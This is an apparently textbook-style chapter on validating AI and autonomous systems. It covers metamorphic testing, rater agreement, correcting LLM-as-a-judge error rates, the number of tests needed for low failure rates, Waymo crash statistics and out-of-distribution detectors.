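A tester who can't judge one output may still know how two outputs should relate. This known relationship is called a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates $e^x$. Few people know $e^{0.3}$ by heart, but $e^{0.3} \times e^{-0.3}$ must equal 1, apart from rounding. The tester can therefore run the program on $0.3$ and $-0.3$ and check that the two outputs multiply to 1.

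For a route planner, a useful relation is that closing a road can never shorten the shortest route, because any route that remains was also available before. So if the planner reports a shortest route of 42 kilometres, and then one of 39 kilometres after the tester closes a bridge, at least one answer is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know the true shortest route, and can repeat the test on thousands of maps.

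A planner could pass every one of these tests and still be useless. A planner that always answers "60 kilometres" never reports a shorter route after a road closes, and neither does one that always reports twice the true distance. Adding more relations helps. For example, doubling the length of every road should double the answer, which catches the first planner. Comparing the answer with the total length of the roads on the route catches the second, though that is an ordinary property check.

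The relation also has to be true of the task. With fixed road lengths, the rule about closures necessarily holds. But if the planner predicts driving times in traffic, closing a road can speed everyone up because drivers choose different routes (Braess's paradox). A tester who applied the rule there would raise false alarms.

Metamorphic relations need not involve arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe how Zhou and others used them to test search engines. Someone looking for a paper in a digital library tried two specific searches, which found nothing, and then a general search, which found the paper. These results were inconsistent, whatever the right ones were. One of the relations is that a query that should return the combined results of two narrower queries must return at least as many results as either of them.

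For the server agent, a tester might rename a machine throughout the logs and check that the agent still makes the same decision. Agents built on language models often vary from run to run, so a single changed decision is weak evidence that the name matters. But if the agent deletes files in 12 of 100 runs under the old name and 31 of 100 under the new one, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Barr and colleagues mention similar statistical versions for programs with random output. They consider the automatic discovery of relations the biggest unsolved challenge, since people usually have to work them out by hand.

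### Expert judgement and measured disagreement

For many outputs, the only available oracle is a subject expert. An expert can notice a problem that nobody listed as a property to check, and can judge an answer that no second system would have given. But experts disagree, and a validator who asks only one can't tell how much they disagree.

Suppose two engineers independently judge the same 200 actions by the server agent. Each calls 20 of them harmful, but they agree on only 10 of those. They also agree that 170 actions were harmless, so their verdicts match on 180 of 200, or 90%. That sounds reassuring until one considers how often they would match by chance. Two people who each flag a random 10% would agree on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82\%$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

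$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The engineers called 30 different actions harmful between them but agreed on only 10. A validator who relied on either engineer alone would report a harm rate of 10%. Counting only the actions that both called harmful would lower the rate to 5%, and counting every action that either called harmful would raise it to 15%.

The disagreements are worth reading individually. If the engineers differ mainly over short outages at night, the definition of harm probably needs a clause about such outages. If one of the engineers overlooked something, a third opinion or a discussion can settle the case. High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two people with the same training may share a misconception. Anonymising the answers, as Knauf and colleagues did with their panel, at least keeps the experts from favouring human answers over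 the machine's.

### Language models as graders

Experts are slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model grade the outputs instead, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The developer gives the model a rubric and an output, and the model returns a verdict, usually with reasons. The model can apply criteria that would be hard to program, such as whether a reply was polite.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied how outputs were judged without a correct answer on file for an agent that takes food and drink orders. They generated random test conversations of five to nine customer messages, mostly for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model graded each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice, and personalised its service. Separately, an automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.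 Reviewers then read the complete transcripts, including the agent's calls to the menu and the ordering system.

In the first batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the automatic system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. The counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share caught in the first batch runs from 6% to 55%.

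Zhang and colleagues traced most of the failure in these results to the software around the language model, not to an inability to detect defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. By the researchers' keyword count, 114 of the notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms an order. The rubric had no category for either problem, so the model recorded 113 of those notes as faults in "brand voice". The gate didn't use the model's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

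Despite its title, the study therefore reveals little about how well the model detects defects. It is good evidence that a validator has to test the whole path from the grader's verdict to the final decision, for instance by planting a known defect and checking that the conversation fails. Making the gate act on every note could create a new problem, because it would have failed 57% of the conversations, including any in which the model had raised a false alarm.

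The grader was also better at catching faults within a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depended on earlier parts of the conversation. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's last reply might be polite, but to judge it, the grader has to check the allergy mentioned earlier against the items in the cart.

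### Correcting for the grader's errors

If a validator knows how often a grader errs, she can correct its count. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. Let $\theta$ be the true share of bad outputs. The grader flags some bad outputs correctly and some good ones by mistake, so

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

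Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this way for language models:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 flags 6% of outputs. The true rate is then $0.01 / 0.85$, or about 1.2%. With 10,000 outputs, the numbers come out like this:

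| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 106 | 12 | 118 |
| Good | 494 | 9,388 | 9,882 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

More than four in five flags are false alarms, because good outputs far outnumber bad ones. The raw figure of 6% is five times the true rate.

The bias can also go the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It would score a system that is right half the time at 60% and one that is right 90% of the time at only 84%, so a real gap of 40 percentage points would appear as 24 in the raw scores.

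To estimate the grader's error rates, people have to judge a calibration set, a sample of outputs that the grader also judges. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for chance variation in both the calibration set and the main test. In one of their settings, about 200 human judgements are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, provided the grader judges so many outputs in the main test that chance variation there has little effect. They also show how to divide the human judgements between correct and incorrect outputs. A small pilot shows whether the grader's error rate on correct outputs or on incorrect ones contributes more uncertainty, and people can then judge more outputs of that kind.

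An interval that wide would be useless for estimating how often rare failures occur. In the example above, the corrected rate would fall from 1.2% to zero if specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, and rise to 2.3% if it were 0.96. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, a validator would need human judgements on about 1,800 good outputs.

The server agent is an even harder case. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the grader would flag about 1,017 of its 20,000 daily actions if one in 1,000 were harmful, and about 1,000 if only one in 100,000 were. The daily count typically varies by about 30 by chance. Averaging over many days would reduce this variation, but the validator would still need to know the specificity to within less than a tenth of a percentage point. That would take at least a quarter of a million human judgements, enough for her to count the harmful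 actions directly instead of using the grader.

### When the correction fails

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's $J$. A perfect grader has $J = 1$ and one that guesses at random has $J = 0$. The smaller $J$ is, the more dividing by it magnifies errors in the numerator. A gate that never flags anything, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' 100 conversations, has sensitivity 0 and specificity 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and no correction can recover the true rate.

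When an estimate is corrected for a grader's errors, it comes out negative if the grader flags a smaller share of items than its false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the language model GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers make similar points. On 164 calibration pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, which means a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study therefore sets the estimate to zero whenever the model calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The specificity is based on 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the model got three wrong. The study then applies these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments from two human reviewers, which were absent from the calibration set. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the rates carry over.

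The main dispute about these corrections is whether error rates transfer. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, provided the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Under that condition, a developer could calibrate a grader once and reuse the result for every new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on exam questions with known answers, so that he could measure each model's true accuracy. He compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using Mistral Large as the grader.

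In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. It appeared 12.7 points behind in the raw grades and 33 points behind after correction with shared calibration, with a confidence interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers, with a $J$ of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Calibrating separately for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

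Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts from the accuracy that people measured on the calibration set and uses the grader only to adjust that figure, giving a worse grader less weight. In biology it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and the confidence interval still excluded the true lead.

The biology results are an extreme case, since the grader was barely better than chance for one model. But the shortcut also failed in mathematics, where the grader was better and its $J$ didn't differ clearly between the models. The two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points and excluded a tie. Lee and colleagues' result is mathematically sound, but a developer can't assume its condition holds. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, with confidence intervals,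 and making a weaker claim when these figures look bad. For the server agent, this means collecting new human judgements for each new version, even if the grader hasn't changed.

### When checking is easier than producing

These substitutes are most useful when checking an output takes less work than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, Reluplex may need days to find an input on which an ACAS Xu network breaks a rule, but an engineer can then confirm the violation immediately by running the network on that input.

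A claim that nothing better or worse exists is usually harder to check. A driver can confirm that a route is 42 kilometres long by adding up its roads, but this doesn't show that no shorter route exists. Sometimes the system can supply extra evidence that makes the check easy. Suppose a route planner also lists the shortest distance from the start to every junction. A simple program with no method for finding routes can then confirm that each road is at least as long as the difference between the distances listed for its two ends. If that holds, no route can reach the destination in less than its listed distance.

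Other outputs can't be checked so quickly. To confirm that a summary of a 300-page contract left out nothing important, a reviewer has to read the contract. A reviewer may be able to confirm quickly that each bug in a list is real, but has to search the program again to check that the list is complete. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet, as when the server agent moves a database to a machine that may not handle next month's traffic.

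## Choosing test situations and calculating how much evidence is enough

A validator who can judge outputs still has to choose which situations to test, and that choice determines which conclusions the results can support. Testing a random sample of real use lets the validator estimate the failure rate. Deliberately searching for failures usually finds more of them, but reveals little about how often they will happen in real use.

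### Sampling real use

For the server agent, random sampling means drawing actions from the log so that each has the same chance of selection. The sample reflects the company's ordinary mix of work without anyone having to describe it, but only for the period the log covers. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can lead to too much confidence, because it assumes that most future data will resemble the data already collected.

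Random samples also contain few rare events. Suppose again that 400 of the agent's 20,000 daily actions are deletions and that all the harm comes from them. The first version's 20 harmful actions a day then make up 5% of its deletions. A random sample of 1,000 actions would include about 20 deletions, one of them harmful. A sample of 1,000 deletions would include about 50 harmful ones, enough to look for common causes. To estimate the overall rate, the validator multiplies the rate of harm among deletions by the share of actions that are deletions, which gives $0.05 \times 0.02 = 1/1{,}000$. She also has to sample the other actions, since in practice she wouldn't know that they were harmless.

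### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures need two conditions at once, such as a heavy load and a particular operating-system version. Suppose the validator cares about four conditions with three settings each: the time, the load, the type of alert and the operating-system version (A, B or C). Testing every combination takes $3^4 = 81$ tests, but nine are enough to include every pair of settings. Each cell here is one test:

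| | Low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | disk alert, A | network alert, B | memory alert, C |
| Night | network alert, C | memory alert, A | disk alert, B |
| Weekend | memory alert, B | disk alert, C | network alert, A |

Each pair of settings from different conditions, such as a memory alert and version B, occurs in exactly one of the nine tests. But the tests include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings, so they would miss a failure that occurs only with a network alert at night under high load.

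Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give some reason to accept such gaps. They examined recorded failures in several kinds of software and found that none took more than six simultaneous conditions to trigger, and most took far fewer. But they studied programs written by people. A neural network combines thousands of input values in every calculation, so a validator can't assume the same limit.

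### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation lets a tester stage situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, records of human crashes don't include crashes that only software would cause.

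A computer can also search a simulator for failures instead of drawing situations at random. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) did this for a prototype of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Their program scored an encounter higher if the aircraft nearly collided and lower if the encounter required improbable events. Over many runs, the search moved towards the most likely ways for the system to fail. Ellis and colleagues mention another program, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, for choosing test cases when a system has too many possible states to try them all.

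If a program searches for difficult situations and the system fails in 40 of the 1,000 it tries, the failure rate in real use isn't 4%. To estimate that rate, testers have to work out how often each situation occurs in real use and weight it accordingly. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because a better search might have found some.

A fixed set of tests loses its value once a system passes all of them. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) proposes "scenario coevolution", in which a pool of test cases develops in competition with the system. Once the server agent can handle a full disk, the next test might add a backup in progress, and the one after that a misleading alert. If the developers then train the agent on these scenarios, its success no longer shows how it would handle new ones. The scenarios might also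 drift towards combinations that never happen in practice. The validator therefore needs a random sample of real use that the developers have not used for training.

### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage is useless for neural networks, so *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The paper's tool altered images to raise this share and, at the same time, to make several networks built for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including some in networks that steer cars.

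High neuron coverage is easy to reach without testing much. In a network with 300 units, two inputs could switch on every unit between them, leaving nearly all of the $2^{300}$ possible on/off patterns untried. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) suggests that tools like DeepXplore find errors because they search for inputs that fool the network, and that the coverage itself contributes little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test sets with higher neuron coverage and found that these sets detected fewer defects and contained less natural-looking inputs.

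In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) tried to improve neuron coverage by measuring how the outputs of a whole layer vary together instead of counting units one at a time. For *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained 32,200 models and confirmed that tests chosen by the network's uncertainty about its answer reveal errors sooner than tests chosen by neuron coverage. Refined coverage measures may still help testers vary their inputs, but a validator shouldn't accept a coverage percentage as evidence that a network is safe.

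### Estimating what the tests have not met

Past observations can indicate how much remains unseen. Suppose engineers have sorted 3,000 of the company's incidents into kinds, and 60 of those kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{\text{observations}} = \frac{60}{3{,}000} = 2\%$$

We can see why by treating one of the 3,000 incidents, chosen at random, as the next to arrive. It would be new only if no other incident were of the same kind, which is true of 60 of the 3,000. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses it in software testing to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal new behaviour.

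Because of this 2%, the server agent has to be very reliable in situations that neither it nor its developers have seen. Suppose for simplicity that it takes one action per incident. Even if it never made a mistake with familiar incidents, it could meet its target only if it caused harm in no more than one in 2,000 of the new ones, because $0.00001 / 0.02 = 0.0005$.

The estimate varies by chance. If another 30 kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from 1.3% to 2.7%. The definition of a "kind" matters more. If engineers count a disk alert on each machine as its own kind, many more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise, whereas grouping all disk alerts together will lower it. They should therefore group incidents by differences that could change the right response, and settle the grouping before looking at the result. The calculation also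 assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, so opening a new data centre could immediately invalidate the 2% estimate.

### Counting tests when none of them fail

The next job is to work out how many tests would support the claimed failure rate. Suppose each action has the same probability $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ actions in a row are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The validator wants this chance to be no more than 5% if the agent's true rate is as high as the limit, so that an agent at the limit would rarely pass. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

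$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. For the owner's limit of one harmful action in 100,000, $n$ is about 300,000. The agent takes that many actions in 15 days. People would need 7,500 hours to judge them at 90 seconds each. If the judges notice only 90% of harmful actions, $n$ rises to about 333,000.

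Disproving the claim takes much less testing. Version 1's true rate is one harmful action in 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of producing at least one in its first 3,000 actions. The agent takes that many actions in under four hours, and people can judge them in 75 hours.

An agent can also fail the test even when it satisfies the claim. If its true rate of harmful actions were one in a million, ten times better than the owner requires, it would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one in 300,000 actions. Developers who want to be confident of passing need an agent much better than the limit, or a longer test that allows some failures.

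### What one failure does to the figure

If the validator allows one harmful action, she has to add the probability of seeing exactly one to the probability of seeing none:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

For small $p$, the solution is $n \approx 4.74/p$. The figures for the server agent are:

| Harmful actions allowed | Actions needed | Days of the agent's work | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
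| 0 | 300,000 | 15 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 24 | 11,900 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 31 | 15,700 |

One failure in the original 300,000 would mean that the validator could rule out only rates above about one in 63,000.

She should choose a row before testing begins. Suppose she plans for zero failures, sees one and then extends the test to 474,000. An agent exactly at the limit can now pass with no failures in the original test or one in the extended test, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the developers fix the fault instead, the agent has changed, and the earlier results may no longer fully apply to it.

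### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The server agent's test is demanding but possible. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows why the same approach fails for the software that keeps an airliner flying. Its example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

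Butler and Finelli then examine ways around the problem. One is to record how the time between failures grows as engineers remove bugs, and project the trend. But each remaining bug takes longer to appear, so the data run out long before the projection reaches the target.

Running several separately written programs and letting them vote does not shorten the testing needed. If three programs each fail in one of every 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, then two of them fail in the same hour only about three times in $10^{10}$ hours. But the failures may not be independent, and to confirm by experiment that joint failures are that rare, engineers would have to test for as long as they would have tested a single program against the original target.

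Their argument applies to failure rates below about $10^{-7}$ an hour and does not rule out using tests to support more modest claims. It shows that failure counts cannot establish the reliability of very reliable systems, not that such systems are impossible to build.

### The miles that self-driving cars would need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how much test driving self-driving cars would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This figure follows from the zero-failure rule, since $3/p$ with $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take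 twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. In 2016, according to GlobalSpec, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

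Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about 1 million miles would be enough. He argued that driverless cars would still have the features that stop crashes from becoming fatal, such as seat belts and airbags. This is reasonable, but it assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car that rarely scraped a bumper but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian could have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

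### What Waymo's record shows

The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. That is over 200 times the 2016 record. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
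| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, even with a count as small as three. If the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

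Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, which limits comparisons. Waymo replies that almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so a larger human total barely affects it. Waymo is right about the arithmetic, and the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many miles its own cars have driven and how large the difference in accident rates is.

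Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they do not establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure requires that no deaths occur, and it uses a national average that includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Its totals also combine all past software releases.

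Independent research supports a lower crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the crash reports that companies must file with the US government. Many of these describe contact so slight that a human driver would never have called the police, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The researchers' judgements were subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo.

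The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. The studies also cover different years. Waymo's cars do 90% better in one comparison and 76% better in the other.

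Teoh and colleagues' data also show that a record without deaths can be weak evidence of safety. They found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would also have none in 50 million miles about a third of the time.

Critics quoted by Infobae say that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic braking works. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that also compared its cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. This result answers the objection about old cars better than the one about distracted drivers.

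An average can also hide a specific fault. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases, as Infobae reports. For example, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under federal investigation happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. These violations are consistent with the lower injury rate, but a validator who looked only at that rate would never have found the problem. A separate rule about school buses, with its own tests, could have exposed it.

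### Starting from earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule ignores everything the validator knew before testing began. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. Suppose that earlier evidence makes the validator 90% sure that a new version of the server agent harms something once in 100,000 actions. She gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that it is as bad as version 1, at one in 1,000. After $n$ harmless actions, the odds that the agent is bad are

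$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{0.999}{0.99999}\right)^{n}$$

About 750 harmless actions bring her confidence up to 95%, compared with 300,000 under the zero-failure rule.

Most of this saving comes from the unrealistic assumption that the agent has one of exactly two failure rates. A rate of one in 50,000 would make the claim false, but a validator could hardly distinguish it from one in 100,000 after 750 actions. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops a more cautious method. The validator states only what she can justify, for example that she is 90% sure the rate is no higher than one in a million. The calculation then uses the prior consistent with that statement that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

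For the server agent, the most pessimistic prior puts the 90% probability at exactly one in a million and the other 10% just above the owner's limit. She then needs about 83,000 harmless actions, which take 2,075 hours to judge. This is still far fewer actions than the zero-failure rule requires, but the number depends on her being 90% sure. If she is only 50% sure, the same method requires about 327,000 actions, more than the zero-failure rule does.

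The prior therefore needs its own justification. Simulations could justify it if someone had checked them against real incidents. An earlier version's record is relevant if the new version behaves similarly, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how heavily claims about very low failure rates depend on the prior. If the validator begins with no preference among failure rates and then observes 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only one half. Confidence in a billion failure-free hours on that evidence would come almost entirely from the prior.

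### Dependent tests and changed conditions

Counting tests as evidence also assumes that they are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another. The server agent's actions probably aren't independent. Suppose its 300,000 actions belong to 6,000 incidents of 50 actions each. If the agent misunderstands an incident, it might get most of the 50 actions wrong, whereas it might get them all right if it understands the incident. In the extreme case, where all the actions in an incident succeed or fail together, the validator has only 6,000 independent tests, and a record with no failures rules out only failure rates above about one in 2,000.

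Real data usually lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe the similarity within a group by a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for identical ones. With groups of $m$ actions, the number of independent tests is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even with $\rho = 0.1$, the 300,000 actions provide only as much evidence as about 51,000 independent ones. Repeating tests creates the same problem. Running 1,000 simulated incidents 300 times each produces 300,000 runs, but they show only how the agent handles those 1,000 incidents. Sampling one action from each of many different incidents gives better evidence for the same amount of judging, though it requires a longer record.

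A change in conditions can invalidate the calculation even if every test was independent. Suppose the agent harms something once in a million routine actions and once in 5,000 unusual ones. While 2% of its work is unusual, its overall rate of harm is about one in 200,000, well within the owner's limit. If the company then buys a competitor and the unusual share rises to 10%, the rate becomes about one in 48,000, twice the limit. The agent hasn't changed, and the original test was accurate for the conditions at the time.

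More testing under the old conditions would not have revealed this. The validator can report results separately for routine and unusual work, so the owner can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. That helps only with the kinds of work that the tests included. The cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow, so even 271 million miles are little evidence about driving in snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey restricts the finding to operations "on a limited scale".

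## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back to safe behaviour

When the server agent is outside its operating domain, its claim requires it to change nothing and page an engineer. The agent can follow that rule only if it or a separate monitor detects inputs unlike those the developers prepared the agent for.

### How detectors score an input

Most detectors give each input a number and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. The simplest number is the network's own confidence. A network that chooses among several answers computes a score $z_k$ for each one, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

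$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the server agent's scores for restarting, moving and deleting are 4, 1 and 0. The highest probability is then about 94%. If the scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, it is only 51%, so a detector that requires at least 70% would raise an alarm.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that low confidence shows only that the network is unsure which of its known answers fits. The network can be unsure about a familiar input that is ambiguous, or confident and wrong about a new one. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs might confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

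Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. They usually compare features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final answer. For a feature vector $f$, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is given by

$$d^2 = \min_c\, (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary. Suppose there is one class and two independent features: memory use, which averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10, and errors per minute, which average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 80% and 5 errors has $d^2 = (20/10)^2 = 4$. A reading of 60% and 9 errors has $d^2 = (4/1)^2 = 16$, so it is much more unusual.

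A distance score is only useful if the network's features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it had never needed to distinguish from cats. The Mahalanobis score rated a random dog picture as less familiar than a random picture from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

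Developers can also train several networks for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a file is safe to delete. If all four give 50%, their predictions are uncertain but identical. If two give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the predictions conflict. A common score is the entropy (uncertainty, measured in bits) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is 0 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. But networks trained on the same data may all make the same confident mistake, and Li and colleagues argue that combining models doesn't solve the underlying problem.

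Finally, a monitor can check an input against physical or logical facts, which requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs. If a 1,000 GB disk reports 640 GB used and 290 GB free, then 70 GB are missing, and the monitor can raise an alarm if the discrepancy exceeds, say, 10 GB. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, such as where it makes contact and how hard it grips, and run-time monitors could detect faults that the engineers introduced on purpose.

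### Comparisons on images

Most research on detectors uses image classifiers. One common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Another is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when it is set to flag 5% of familiar ones.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers of everyday objects. These are the results for their most accurate classifier, each with whichever detector did best on that collection:

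| Unfamiliar images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% |
| Objects outside the known classes, checked by hand (NINCO) | 16.9% |
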